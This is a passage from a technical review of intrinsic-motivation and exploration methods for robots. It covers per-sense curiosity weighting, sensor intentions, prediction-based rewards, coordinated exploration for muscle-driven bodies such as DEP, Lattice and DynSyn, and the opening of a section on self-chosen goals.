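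The units of the readings matter as much as the number of readings. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as they often do in programs, and touch readings stay between 0 and 1, the small camera's error becomes about 166,000, while the touch error remains 0.49.

Averaging within each sense, as in the last two columns, removes the effect of the number of sensors. It also gives each touch reading 64 times the weight of a camera reading, so a single faulty touch sensor could dominate the reward as the camera did before. Someone still has to choose a weight for each sense or find a rule for setting it.

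### A separate weight for each sense

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, set the weights by hand. Their simulated robot resembles a truck crane, with two driven wheels and an arm with two joints. It has the sensors used in the calculation above: a 16-by-16 camera that also records distance, 16 touch sensors on its body and arm, and four numbers for the angles and speeds of its joints. Each touch sensor measures the fraction of the last time step it was in contact with something.

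The robot also receives two "voices" as coded words, not sound. One gives it a command, such as "push left blue dumbbell". The other is a tutor's and names any goal the robot has just achieved, even if it wasn't the one commanded.

The program calculates curiosity separately for each sense:

1. Before an observation arrives, the world model uses its memory and the last motor command to form an expectation for each sense. The expectation is a probability distribution over a compressed description, $z$, of what the robot is about to sense.
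2. When the observation arrives, the model revises the distribution.
3. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the revised distribution $q$ and the earlier one $p$ measures how much that sense told the robot.
4. The program multiplies each divergence by the weight of its sense and adds up the results.

The total reward is

$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \sum_i \eta_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(z_{t,i}) \,\big\Vert\, p(z_{t,i})\,\big] + \alpha H_t,$$

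where $i$ runs over the senses, $\eta_i$ is the weight of each one, and $r^{e}_t$ is the extrinsic reward for carrying out the command. $H_t$ measures how random the motor commands are, so the last term pays the robot for varying its movements.

VIME applied the same divergence to the parameters of the world model. Tinker and colleagues apply it to the model's belief about the current situation, so the reward no longer depends directly on the number of pixels. They still gave vision a weight of only 0.03, compared with 1 for both touch and proprioception and 0.3 for the tutor's voice. The divergence for vision therefore has to be about 33 times as large as for touch to produce the same reward. The command added no reward because it stays the same throughout an episode.

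The design also partly protects against noise. Training teaches the model to predict the next observation from its compressed descriptions, and penalizes the same divergence that the policy is rewarded for increasing. Static in the current image doesn't help predict the next one, so the penalty discourages the model from recording it. A random change that lasted several steps would help with prediction, so it could keep producing reward.

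Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 possible commands. The robots trained on 60 of them, and the other 120 tested whether they could combine familiar words in new ways. Each episode placed two objects in the arena and lasted up to 30 steps. "Touch the top", for example, required the hand to stay in contact with the right object, high above the floor, for three steps in a row. The team trained ten robots with different random seeds at each level of curiosity, for 60,000 episodes each.

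Robots with curiosity about every sense and the tutor's voice carried out 85.1% of the untrained commands, compared with 41% for robots without curiosity. After another 60,000 training episodes, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8%. They could therefore learn to generalise without curiosity, but curiosity roughly halved the training time.

The robots without curiosity also earned extrinsic reward for success and a bonus for varied movement, so the experiment measures what curiosity adds to these rewards. The tutor's voice further complicates the comparison because the tutor speaks only when the robot has achieved one of the 180 goals that the designers defined. Rewarding the robot for being surprised by the voice is therefore close to rewarding it for achieving goals that it cannot yet achieve reliably. However, a third group of robots, curious only about vision, touch and proprioception,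 also did better than the robots without curiosity.

The three groups differ in which senses earned any reward, so comparing them does not show whether 0.03 was a good weight for vision, or how badly the robots would have done with equal weights.

*Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026), a chart from the team's institute, the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), shows that the speed-up was greatest on complex tasks such as pushing. This may be because the reward for touch led the robots to touch objects sooner. OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* reports that robots halfway through training still knocked objects over, although no command required it.

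Learning to predict also seems to have helped, even when it earned no reward. With all six verbs to learn, robots with a world model but no curiosity succeeded on 41% of the untrained commands, while a conventional learning algorithm with memory but no world model succeeded on almost none. The conventional algorithm reached about 59% when it had only three verbs to learn.

Vocabulary size had a larger effect than curiosity. The team cut the vocabulary to four verbs, four colours and three shapes (48 commands) and again trained the robots on a third of the commands. Success on untrained commands fell from 85.1% to 29%. With the larger vocabulary, the robots practised each verb with more colours and shapes, so they could learn the verb's meaning separately from any one object.

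In a further experiment, the team swapped the meanings of two commands, so that "watch magenta pillar" earned a reward for being near the green pole. Nine of ten robots got better at these exceptions, then worse, then better again, much as children say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. The robots' final success on the exceptions averaged 51% but ranged from 5% to 90%, so some hardly learned the swap.

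### Comparing an error with its usual size

Hand-set weights have to change whenever the sensors do. A program can avoid some of this work by comparing each error with the error it usually makes in the same circumstances. DySCOVER, the method in *Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026), does this for two rewards that both come from one camera. It uses no touch or joint readings, but it too has to combine errors with different typical sizes.

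The robot, a simulated arm with a human-like hand, watches itself through a fixed camera with 320 by 320 pixels. One network compresses each image and rebuilds it from the compressed version. Its error is the visual reward, $r^V$, which is high for images unlike those it has trained on. A world model predicts the next compressed image from the current one and the robot's action, and its error, $e_t$, is the predictive reward. The two can disagree, since a robot may arrive at a familiar view by a movement whose result it could not predict. The policy earns

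$$r_t = \alpha\, r^V_t + \beta\, r^W_t,$$

where $r^W$ is the predictive reward and designers choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to balance the two.

If $r^W$ is simply the prediction error, the arm learns to make large, jerky movements. A big swing changes the image more than a small one, so it leaves more room for error, whether or not the robot learns anything useful from it. Zarifis and colleagues therefore trained another network to estimate the usual error, $b_t$, for the current image, action and recent history. Apart from a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite, the corrected reward is

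$$r^W_t = \max\!\left(0,\; \log \frac{e_t}{b_t}\right).$$

Suppose a wide swing usually produces an error of 0.50 and now produces 0.55, while a gentle push usually produces 0.05 and now produces 0.15. The swing has the larger raw error, but its corrected reward is only 0.10, compared with 1.10 for the push. Bhaskara and Wang's critic makes a similar correction by subtracting an expected error, but a ratio has the further advantage of not depending on units, so the reward would be the same if every error were 100 times larger.

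The team measured success by how accurately the first network could rebuild 3,000 images it had not collected itself, which showed the robot in random positions. The table gives the mean squared error after 10 million steps.

| How the robot chose its movements | Error (× 10⁻⁴) | Change from visual reward only |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.08 | 25.9% higher |
| Visual reward only | 3.24 | – |
| Predictive reward only | 3.12 | 3.7% lower |
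| Both, without the correction | 3.02 | 6.8% lower |
| Both, with the correction | 2.77 | 14.5% lower |

DySCOVER took about 4 million steps to reach the error that the visual reward reached after 10 million. Across three random seeds, the standard deviation was 1.8% of the average error for the visual reward and 4.1% for DySCOVER. The 14.5% gain is much larger than this variation, but the 3.7% difference in the middle of the table could easily be due to chance. On a different arm, the gain was 9.5%.

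After the team added objects to the scene and trained for another million steps, the largest distance the arm moved any object averaged 17.9 cm with DySCOVER and 12.2 cm with the visual reward alone. In one plotted episode, the predictive reward tended to rise while an object was moving, but the visual reward did not. These results concern the quality of the robot's vision, and the team has not yet tested whether better reconstruction helps a robot carry out a task.

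### Rewarding one reading at a time

The senses compete only because the program adds them together. Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration* by giving each sensor reading its own rewards and each reward a separate policy, which they call an intention. For instance, one policy is rewarded for switching on the touch sensor and another for keeping it off.

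For a reading $z$ that can range from $z_{\min}$ to $z_{\max}$, a policy can earn a reward for holding the reading near a target value $\hat z$, usually the minimum or maximum:

$$r_t = 1 - \frac{|z_t - \hat z|}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}}.$$

Alternatively, it can earn a reward for raising the reading, or for lowering it if the sign is reversed:

$$r_t = \frac{z_t - z_{t-1}}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}}.$$

Dividing the change in each sensor's reading by that sensor's range makes different sensors comparable. If a joint can turn through 180 degrees, a 90-degree turn counts as 0.5, and a touch sensor's reading that rises halfway up its scale also counts as 0.5.

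The second formula subtracts as much for a change in the wrong direction as it adds for an equal change in the right one. If touch rises by 0.8 and then falls back, the total is zero. When the team removed the penalty, the robot exploited the formula by moving its gripper back and forth in front of the camera, hiding and revealing a block, and received a reward each time.

A camera has too many pixels for this scheme. The small camera in the earlier calculation would need 2,048 policies, one to raise and one to lower each number. Hertweck and colleagues instead had the program find all pixels of a chosen colour and calculate their average horizontal and vertical position. Each colour gives two readings, and an intention to raise one of them is an intention to move the coloured object across the image.

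The robot switches between intentions three times per episode, following each for ten seconds, and stores everything in one memory. Off-policy learning lets every policy, including one for the task itself, train on all the data.

In simulation, the arm had to lift a block 15 cm, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Without intentions, it never learned to do this. With four intentions, all based on the camera, it lifted the block deliberately after about 2,000 episodes on each of 64 simulated copies. In another test, with two blocks, the team used 22 intentions covering touch, joint angles and the camera. The arm again learned to lift, with the help of a program that learned which intentions to schedule.

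On a physical arm, the team used the four camera intentions and two touch intentions. The arm first pushed the block around, then learned to move it to the side of the basket, where it made its first successful contacts. It then quickly learned to grasp. It took about 9,000 episodes, or six days, to learn to lift the block reliably.

This is direct evidence that a reward for touch can work on a real robot, but it doesn't show how much touch contributed. An active touch sensor was one of the two conditions for success, so the touch reward directly rewarded part of the task. The simulated arm had learned to lift without any touch reward.

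Oudeyer and Kaplan held that an intrinsic reward should not depend on what the channels mean. The formulas meet this criterion, but the choice of colour does not, because a designer who picks the block's colour has already decided that the block matters. The team reduced this dependence on the designer by adding up the rewards for many colours, and the robot could then learn to lift objects of different colours. The scheme still failed when too much of the background matched the block, because the arm then changed the average position by covering background pixels with its gripper instead of moving the block.

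Unlike a reward for surprise, these rewards do not fade as the robot learns. A robot that has mastered pressing its touch sensor receives the same reward for the thousandth press as for the first, and only the scheduler can switch it to something else.

### Many predictions, each with its own error

A separate reward for each sensor can also fade as the robot learns, if the reward depends on a prediction. For example, a robot can predict how much light its front sensor will receive over the next few seconds if it keeps turning left. This prediction, called a general value function, estimates a discounted sum of light readings, just as an ordinary value function estimates a discounted sum of rewards. With off-policy learning, the robot can improve the prediction whenever it turns left, whatever task it is doing.

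Such predictions take little computation. In *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time* (Modayil, White and colleagues, 2012), a mobile robot learned thousands of them about all of its sensors, updating them ten times a second. *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge* (White, 2015) describes a wheeled robot that learned 2,500 predictions about the results of 300 different policies during six hours of driving. Updating all 2,500 took 91 milliseconds, within the robot's 100-millisecond cycle.

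To decide when a prediction deserves attention, White proposed a measure called unexpected demon error, "demon" being the name for each small program that learns one prediction. For prediction $i$ it is

$$u_i = \left|\frac{\overline{\delta_i}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[\delta_i]} + \epsilon}\right|,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the latest error, the bar means a recent average, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The errors keep their signs. Noise pushes them up as often as down, so their average stays near zero and a broken microphone earns little. If something in the world changes, the errors all lean the same way for a while and $u_i$ rises.

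Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units. Suppose the prediction of battery current is off by 300 milliamps on average, with a standard deviation of 100 milliamps. The measure is 3 whether the program records the current in milliamps or amps.

White tested the measure in an experiment first published with Modayil and Sutton in 2014. The robots in the larger studies learned thousands of predictions, but only two guided behaviour in this experiment. One estimated how soon the robot would bump into something if it drove forward, based on 100 pixels of its camera image. The other estimated how much battery current it would draw if it turned on the spot. Whenever it had to choose an action, the robot took the one whose prediction had the larger unexpected error, or picked at random if both values were below 0.2.

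After several minutes of learning, the experimenters put a five-pound weight on the robot's back. Turning now needed more current, so the unexpected error of the second prediction rose sharply. The robot kept turning until the prediction was accurate again, then went back to driving as before. The weight hardly affected its prediction about bumping.

White points out that the robot could only react to surprises it came across, and suggests training a policy to seek them out by maximising the sum of all the unexpected errors. With thousands of predictions, that sum would bring back part of the original problem. Each error would be on the same scale, but if 2,000 predictions were about the camera and five about touch, the camera would still contribute most of the total.

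*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 rewards to find which works best for making many predictions at once. The study used no robot. Its program had four or eight numbers to predict and chose one to look at in each step. Some numbers were constant, some were pure noise, and some drifted slowly, so the program had to keep checking those. The study tested about 50,000 combinations of rewards and settings, each in 200 runs.

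The best rewards measured the amount of learning. A very simple one, the change in a predictor's weights after each observation, worked well. In this setting, the change equals the error multiplied by the predictor's step size, which controls how far it moves towards each new reading. With a fixed step size of 0.1 and a typical error of 1, a noisy channel would produce a reward of about 0.1 indefinitely. Linke and colleagues therefore used predictors that adjust their own step size. These take larger steps when successive errors keep the same sign and smaller steps when the sign keeps changing, so the reward for noise shrinks towards zero.

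Learning progress, which did well on the noisy microphone earlier, could lead to worse behaviour when the targets drifted. A predictor that follows a drifting target may learn something on every visit without its error falling. Many of a robot's sensor readings drift as its battery runs down, its motors warm up and the daylight changes.

The test was much easier than a robot's problem because each choice gave data to exactly one predictor. When a robot moves its arm, it gives data to all of its predictors at once, and it may need a long sequence of movements to reach a situation where a particular predictor can learn. *Adaptive Exploration for Data-Efficient General Value Function Evaluations* (Jain, Hanna and Precup, 2024) still described how to choose behaviour for learning many such predictions efficiently as an open question.

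## Exploring with many actuators at once

A robot with a few motors can produce movements worth evaluating by issuing random commands, but with dozens or hundreds of muscles, random commands often produce little more than trembling. This is because the number of possible command combinations grows exponentially with the number of actuators, independent random commands largely cancel one another out, and a single reward for the whole body doesn't show which actuators contributed to it.

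### The number of possible commands

The joystick robot already had billions of possible movements, even with only two settings for each number. *DEP-RL* (Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues, 2022) simulates a human arm with 50 muscles. If each muscle could only be on or off, there would be about $10^{15}$ possible commands at any moment. With 600 muscles, about the number in the human body, there would be about $4 \times 10^{180}$. Any real movement needs a sequence of these commands.

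The problem is smaller than these counts make it look, because muscled bodies are overactuated (they have more actuators than degrees of freedom). The human arm's 50 muscles move only seven degrees of freedom, so a vast number of commands have nearly the same effect on the hand. A robot built this way can therefore skip most commands, as long as the ones it tries produce varied movements.

A robot that picks commands at random will practically never make a strong movement if many actuators drive the same joint. Suppose 300 identical actuators each pull a joint left or right at full strength, independently and with equal probability. At least 225 of them must pull right at once for the joint to turn right with at least half its maximum force, and the chance of that is less than 1 in $10^{18}$. To make strong movements more often, the robot can choose outcomes rather than commands, or generate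 its random commands differently.

### Why independent commands cancel

Schumacher and colleagues calculated how quickly the movement shrinks. They replaced one motor with $n$ small ones, each with $1/n$ of its strength, so that the joint stayed as strong as before. If $\hat F_i$ is the force that the original motor would have produced from the $i$-th command, the total force is the average of all the $\hat F_i$, and its variance is

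$$\mathrm{Var}(F) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i} \mathrm{Var}(\hat F_i) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(\hat F_i, \hat F_j).$$

Let every command have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair of commands have the same correlation $r$. The first sum has $n$ terms of size $\sigma^2$, and the second has $n(n-1)$ terms of size $r\sigma^2$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(F) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) r\right).$$

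With 300 actuators and independent commands, the variance of the force is 1/300 of the original motor's, so its spread (the square root of the variance) is 0.058 times the original. If the commands have a correlation $r$ of only 0.1, the spread is 0.32 times the original, more than five times as large as with independent commands. Adding more actuators then makes hardly any difference, because the spread never falls below $\sqrt{r}$ times the original.

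Stronger noise cannot make up for the loss, because actuators have a maximum force. Restoring the original spread with 300 independent actuators would require noise 17 times as large in each one.

For muscles, $r$ refers to their effect on the joint. Muscles can only pull, so contracting the muscles on both sides of an elbow together stiffens the joint without moving it. A useful random command contracts one side while relaxing the other.

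Random commands also cancel over time, because muscles respond slowly. In MuJoCo, the physics simulator used in most of these studies, a muscle's activation follows its command with a time constant of 5 to 80 milliseconds. If the command changes at random every 10 milliseconds, the muscle averages several commands, and much of the noise disappears before it can produce force.

An intrinsic reward does little to help a robot whose hand only trembles near where it started, because the reward for surprise fades before the robot has touched anything.

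### One reward for hundreds of actuators

Even when a random command earns a reward, the learning algorithm receives one number for the whole body and has to determine which actuators to use more. This is known as the credit assignment problem.

A simple case shows how the number of trials needed grows with the number of actuators. Suppose the reward rises in proportion to the sum of the random changes in all the commands, and every actuator counts equally. If the algorithm judges each actuator separately, the changes in all the others act as noise. With $n$ actuators, it needs about $4(n-1)$ trials before the estimated effect of one actuator is twice its statistical uncertainty, which is four trials for two actuators and about 1,200 for 300.

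Real bodies are usually harder, because the effect of one muscle depends on what the others are doing. Schumacher and colleagues give the example of lifting the arm above the shoulder, which requires several muscles to contract together while the opposing ones stay slack. A change in any one of those muscles alone may bring no reward, so the algorithm could discard a command that is part of the solution.

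Making actuators move together reduces the cancellation and also eases this problem, because the algorithm has fewer independent changes to tell apart. But the robot needs information about which actuators belong together.

### Letting the body coordinate the muscles

Differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP), a method that Der and Martius published in 2015, finds this out from the way the body moves. When several muscles change length together, DEP begins to command them together. The version that Schumacher and colleagues use computes the commands $a_t$ as

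$$a_t = \tanh(\kappa\, C s_t + h_t).$$

The list $s_t$ contains one sensor reading per actuator. For a muscle, the reading combines its length and the force on it, on a scale from −1 to 1. The matrix $C$ holds the strength of the connection from each sensor to each actuator, $\kappa$ amplifies the result, and $h_t$ is a bias. The function $\tanh$ keeps the commands between −1 and 1.

All the connections start at zero. The program then updates them continually, using

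$$\tau \dot C = -\dot s_t\, \dot s_{t-\Delta t}^{\top} - C,$$

where $\dot s_t$ is the latest change in the readings and $\dot s_{t-\Delta t}$ is the change a moment earlier. Multiplying the two lists gives one number for every pair of muscles. The first minus sign is there because a muscle shortens when it contracts. The final $-C$ makes old connections fade, at a speed set by $\tau$.

For example, an elbow might have one muscle that bends it and one that straightens it. While the elbow is bending, the bender's reading falls by 0.02 per step and the straightener's rises by 0.02. The update changes the connection from the bender's sensor to its own command by −0.0004, before scaling, and the connection from the straightener's sensor to the bender's command by +0.0004. If the bender's reading is −0.1 and the straightener's is +0.1, both changes increase the bender's command. The same calculation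 for the straightener lowers its command, so the elbow bends further.

Eventually gravity or the joint's limit reverses the movement. The latest changes then have the opposite sign to the earlier ones, so the update reverses the connections and the commands begin to drive the arm back. The delay $\Delta t$ determines how long this phase lasts and so influences the rhythm of the movement. Schumacher and colleagues set the delay to 0.6 seconds for arms and about an eighth of a second for a running ostrich.

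Two further rules keep the body moving:

- **Normalisation.** At every step, the program rescales the connections so that small movements still produce strong commands. Without this, the tiny numbers in the elbow example would have little effect.
- **Bias.** The bias drifts in the opposite direction to the current command. If a muscle holds a joint against its limit, the readings stop changing and DEP has nothing to learn from. The drift weakens the command until the joint comes free.

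DEP explores without computing a reward, scoring what happens, or favoring new situations. The designer must specify which sensor belongs to which actuator. This is easy for a motor with its own angle sensor or a muscle with a length sensor, but a camera pixel belongs to no particular muscle, so this version of DEP does not use vision.

Because DEP cannot pursue a task, Schumacher and colleagues combined it with a learned policy. Adding the two sets of commands together led to chaotic behaviour that hindered learning, so they had DEP and the policy take turns:

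1. At first, DEP alone controls the robot, and the program stores the resulting experience.
2. The policy then takes control. After each of its commands, there is a small chance that DEP takes over for a fixed number of steps.
3. The policy trains on all the stored experience by off-policy learning, with the task's own reward.

DEP keeps updating its connections while the policy is in control, so when it takes over, it continues from whatever the body is doing. In the arm experiments, each command had a 1% chance of switching to DEP, which then kept control for 0.2 seconds, giving it about a sixth of the total time. In the ostrich experiments, DEP took over only once per 2,500 commands on average, and a running episode lasted at most 1,000 commands. DEP probably helped with running mostly through the experience stored at the start, since a version that used it only to generate that experience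 also learned a fast gait.

### What DEP changed in experiments

Schumacher and colleagues tested redundancy on its own by increasing the number of commands to a simulated arm without changing its body. The arm had two joints and moved in a plane. With 600 commands, the force on each joint was the average of 300, as in the calculation above. Each exploration method moved the arm for 50 episodes of ten seconds, and the team measured how much of the reachable area the hand visited. The hand visited less of it as the number of commands grew under every kind of random noise, while DEP covered all of it every time. The comparison favoured the noise, since the team tuned it separately for each number of commands and tuned DEP only once, on a different arm.

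A version of the arm with six muscles was then trained to reach targets, again with up to 600 commands. MPO, a standard off-policy algorithm, performed much worse as the number of commands grew, but MPO with DEP still performed well at 600.

Other tasks used bodies with more real muscles. In the table, hindsight replay means reusing failed attempts as practice for the targets they happened to reach. The numbers are success rates averaged over all of training, so they reflect learning speed as well as final skill.

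| Reaching task | Muscles | MPO alone | With hindsight replay | With DEP | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with two joints | 6 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Human arm | 50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Ostrich neck (foraging) | 52 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

On the ostrich task, hindsight replay alone did nearly as well as hindsight replay combined with DEP, and DEP alone did much worse. Schumacher and colleagues suspect that hindsight replay did well because the ostrich's neck is so flexible that it rarely gets stuck. The human arm has more dead ends, such as poses in which the elbow cannot extend further, and DEP added more there. Good use of old data can therefore replace better exploration in some bodies, but not in the six-muscle arm with 600 commands, where hindsight replay raised success only marginally even after almost 15 million steps.

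Hindsight replay also needs a task with goals that can be swapped, and hopping has none. A simulated human with 18 leg muscles received a reward of 1 for every time step in which its centre of mass was above 1.08 metres and 0 otherwise. MPO alone never encountered a reward, so its return was 0, while MPO with DEP averaged 472. Four of the five trained policies that the team examined hopped, and the fifth raised the centre of mass far enough by lifting a leg above the shoulders.

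DEP helped least when rewards were frequent. A model ostrich with 120 muscles was rewarded for its forward speed at every time step. Its average return over training was 4,432 with DEP and 4,064 without it. Learning was faster with DEP at first, but performance later dropped, and the final results were about the same with and without it. The best policy trained with DEP reached the highest speed recorded on this model, with steps about a metre long, close to those of real ostriches. With MPO alone, the ostrich took half-metre steps, and testing 900 combinations of MPO's settings did not improve final performance.

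### Noise that lasts longer

A simpler remedy is to make each actuator's noise change slowly. With Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, for example, each value is the previous one moved partway back towards zero, plus a small random change. A muscle that happens to contract then keeps contracting long enough to produce some force.

This reduces cancellation over time, but each actuator still has its own independent noise. The correlation $r$ between actuators is zero at any moment, so the spread of the total force still shrinks as the number of actuators grows. Schumacher and colleagues recorded 50 seconds of commands to the ostrich and found strong correlations between muscles with DEP, but no notable ones with time-correlated noise. During the recording, the ostrich lay on the ground and swung its legs alternately, which hints that the body itself can be a source of skills.

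Adding time-correlated noise to MPO helped the human arm learn to reach targets, though less than DEP did. In *Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Chiappa, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested noise that stayed fixed for several steps on muscle-driven tasks, and found that holding it for more than four steps always gave worse results.

### Noise inside the policy network

Chiappa and colleagues wanted noise to be correlated across actuators too, and their method, Lattice, takes the correlations from the policy itself. The last layer of a policy network turns a list of internal features $x$ into commands by multiplying it by a matrix $W$. Ordinary exploration adds independent noise to the commands. Lattice also adds noise to the features:

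$$a = W(x + \varepsilon_x) + \varepsilon_a.$$

If the noise in the features has covariance $\Sigma_x$ and the noise added to the actions has covariance $\Sigma_a$, the commands have covariance $W \Sigma_x W^{\top} + \Sigma_a$. If $W$ contracts three muscles together whenever a certain feature rises, noise that raises that feature also contracts all three.

Noise added before the muscle commands are computed can move a joint more than independent noise in each command. In a simple elbow model, the policy takes the joint's distance from its target, $x$, and sets the straightening muscle to $0.5 + x$ and the bending muscle to $0.5 - x$. The elbow's acceleration is proportional to the difference between the two commands. Independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each command gives this difference a variance of $2\sigma^2$. The same amount of noise in $x$ changes the two commands in opposite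 directions, which gives the difference a variance of $4\sigma^2$. Its standard deviation is therefore 41% larger, although neither command is noisier. In a more realistic elbow with six muscles, a trained network had learned which muscles belonged to the same group, and noise in its features again moved the joint more than independent noise did.

Unlike DEP, Lattice depends on what the policy has already learned. At the start of training, $W$ is random, so the correlations are unrelated to the anatomy. Lattice should therefore be better at refining a movement than at finding a first success.

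On a simulated humanoid learning to run, Lattice got 18% more reward than independent noise, but on four simpler bodies it was no better than existing methods with time-correlated noise. It also directed the noise towards more useful actuators. Compared with independent noise, Lattice reduced the share of variation in the humanoid's arms from 45% to 32% and increased the share in its legs from 40% to 50%.

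On a simulated hand with 39 muscles, Lattice did better at reaching with the fingers and at handling objects. Its policies used 20–60% less energy on these tasks, presumably because opposing muscles worked against each other less often. It had no advantage on tasks that set a random target angle for every joint, and was sometimes worse. Those tasks require controlling each joint separately, so a tendency to move several together is a disadvantage. The extra matrix calculations made training 20–30% slower.

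### Commanding muscles in groups

A designer can also build the coordination into the policy. Neuroscientists have long suspected that the nervous system controls muscles in groups, called muscle synergies, and He, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *DynSyn*, derive such groups from the mechanics of the body before any learning begins:

1. The simulator sets the speed of every joint at random and changes it at intervals, while the muscles receive no commands.
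2. The program records the length of every muscle for 500,000 frames.
3. For each pair of muscles, it measures how closely their lengths change together.
4. A clustering algorithm sorts the muscles into groups with similar changes. For a pair of legs with 100 muscles, the team used 40 groups.
5. During training, the policy chooses one command for each group and a correction for the individual muscles. The permitted size of the corrections grows as training goes on.

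In the credit assignment example, 40 groups would need about 160 trials, compared with nearly 400 for 100 separate muscles. The corrections then restore some of the freedom lost by grouping.

The groups make anatomical sense. In ten repetitions, the program produced almost the same groups each time and never put muscles from the left and right legs in the same group. The largest test of DynSyn used 700 muscles, in a full human body that had to imitate a recorded walk. DynSyn was the only one of the four methods tested that did well, although the imitation reward gave guidance at every step and the comparison did not include Lattice.

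Part of the benefit may have little to do with anatomy. When He and colleagues assigned the leg muscles to 40 groups at random, the policy still learned to walk better than one trained with the standard algorithm SAC, which also rewards varied commands. It did worse than with the real groups, and its results varied more between runs. They suggest that the individual corrections explain why random groups worked at all.

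Recording the muscles is easy in a simulator that can set joint speeds directly. With a physical robot, someone would have to move every joint by other means while the muscles stayed slack.

In *Diff-Muscle*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to fixed muscle groups. Two muscles along the lower spine may work together when the body bends one way and oppose each other when it bends another, so no fixed group is right for both. Zhao and colleagues also argue that a policy that adds individual corrections to group commands still has to explore the full space of muscle commands.

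Their own policy chooses target angles for the joints, and a fixed controller operates the muscles. The controller calculates how long each muscle would be at those angles and contracts the muscles that are currently longer. In simulation, two upper bodies with this controller kept up table-tennis rallies with each other, while learning muscle commands directly failed at the game. The method removes the redundancy, but it requires an accurate model of how every muscle runs across the joints, far more than DEP needs. The designers also supplied a planner that calculated where the racket should meet the ball, so the experiment did not test undirected exploration.

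### How the methods compare on a whole body

The broadest comparison is *MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), which uses one simulated human body with 416 muscles for 22 tasks that involve keeping a posture, moving around, or interacting with objects or uneven ground. Ou and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task with each of four methods. They call the combination of DEP and a learned policy DepRL, and their version of DynSyn builds on SAC. PPO is a standard algorithm that learns only from the current policy's experience. The table gives average success rates.

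| | DynSyn | DepRL | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture (6 tasks) | 57% | 50% | 42% | 0% |
| Locomotion (6 tasks) | 81% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Interaction (10 tasks) | 31% | 51% | 3% | 7% |
| All 22 tasks | 52% | 48% | 13% | 3% |
| Tasks with any success | 16 | 22 | 4 | 1 |

The designers gave detailed rewards for progress, posture and balance, so the robots did not have to wait for a rare success to be rewarded. SAC and PPO still failed at most tasks. Frequent rewards are evidently not enough if the commands to this many muscles are poorly coordinated.

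The gap of 4 percentage points between DynSyn and DepRL is weak evidence about which is better. The released settings use a single random seed, and the two methods differed in network size and in the rule for choosing which version of the policy to test. Ou and colleagues also describe adding DEP's commands to the policy's, which had hindered learning when Schumacher and colleagues did it. If their program works that way, DepRL may be able to score higher than it did here. The comparison did not include Lattice.

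The differences between tasks are too large to dismiss easily. DynSyn succeeded in 96% of running trials and DepRL in 18%, but DepRL did better on sliding terrain (100% to 0%) and at reaching for targets (84% to 0%). This pattern is consistent with the objection that fixed groups suit some movements and obstruct others, though the benchmark did not test the cause. PPO succeeded only on chin-ups, where its 74% success rate beat every other method.

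Ou and colleagues also tested how far the commands can be compressed. They trained a network on expert movements to represent all 416 commands with fewer numbers, and trained a policy to choose those numbers. The policy learned better with 128 numbers than with the full set, but did worse with 64, 32 or 16. Some of the apparent redundancy in a muscled body is therefore useful, and removing too much of it also removes movements that the task requires.

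## Practising self-chosen goals instead of random movements

Muscle groups and correlated noise make a robot's random commands more useful. A robot can also choose its own goal, such as putting its hand on a particular spot on a table, and then look for a movement that achieves it. Researchers call this goal exploration. The robot measures its competence by how close it gets to the goal.

### Why outcomes can be cheaper to explore than commands

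The posture of a robot arm with 15 joints that moves flat over a table takes 15 numbers to describe, but the position of its hand takes only two. If each joint had ten settings, the arm would have $10^{15}$ postures. If the area within reach were divided into 100 squares, an average of 10 trillion postures would put the hand in each square, and the robot would need only one of them to reach that square.

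Trying random postures is a poor way to find even those 100. If every joint can turn freely, the 15 segments point in random directions and largely cancel out, much as independent muscle commands do. The hand's typical distance from the base is $50/\sqrt{15}$, or 13 cm. Only about 2% of postures put the hand more than 25 cm from the base, although three quarters of the reachable area lies beyond that distance. With 50 joints, the share falls to a few postures in a million.

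*Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) gives the example of a robot that learns ten ways to push a ball forward when it could have learned to push it in ten directions. Exploring motor commands tends to teach a robot many ways to produce the same effect.

Goals help even if the robot picks them at random. Péré, Sigaud and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration*, explain that a random goal often lies outside the range of outcomes the robot has produced so far. The robot then tries variations of the movement that came closest to the goal. That movement's outcome is usually at the edge of the range, and some of the variations produce outcomes beyond it. The robot therefore keeps finding new outcomes without calculating how new they are.

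### How the robot chooses and practises a goal

Baranes and Oudeyer's method, SAGG-RIAC (Self-Adaptive Goal Generation – Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity), adds a preference for goals on which the robot's competence is changing. The program divides the goal space, the set of outcomes from which the robot picks, into regions, much as Oudeyer and colleagues' system did with sensor readings and commands. One round goes like this:

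1. **Pick a goal.** In 70% of rounds, the program chooses a region with a probability that rises with its interest, then a random goal inside it. In 20%, it picks a goal anywhere. In the remaining 10%, it chooses an interesting region and sets a goal near the one the robot did worst on there.
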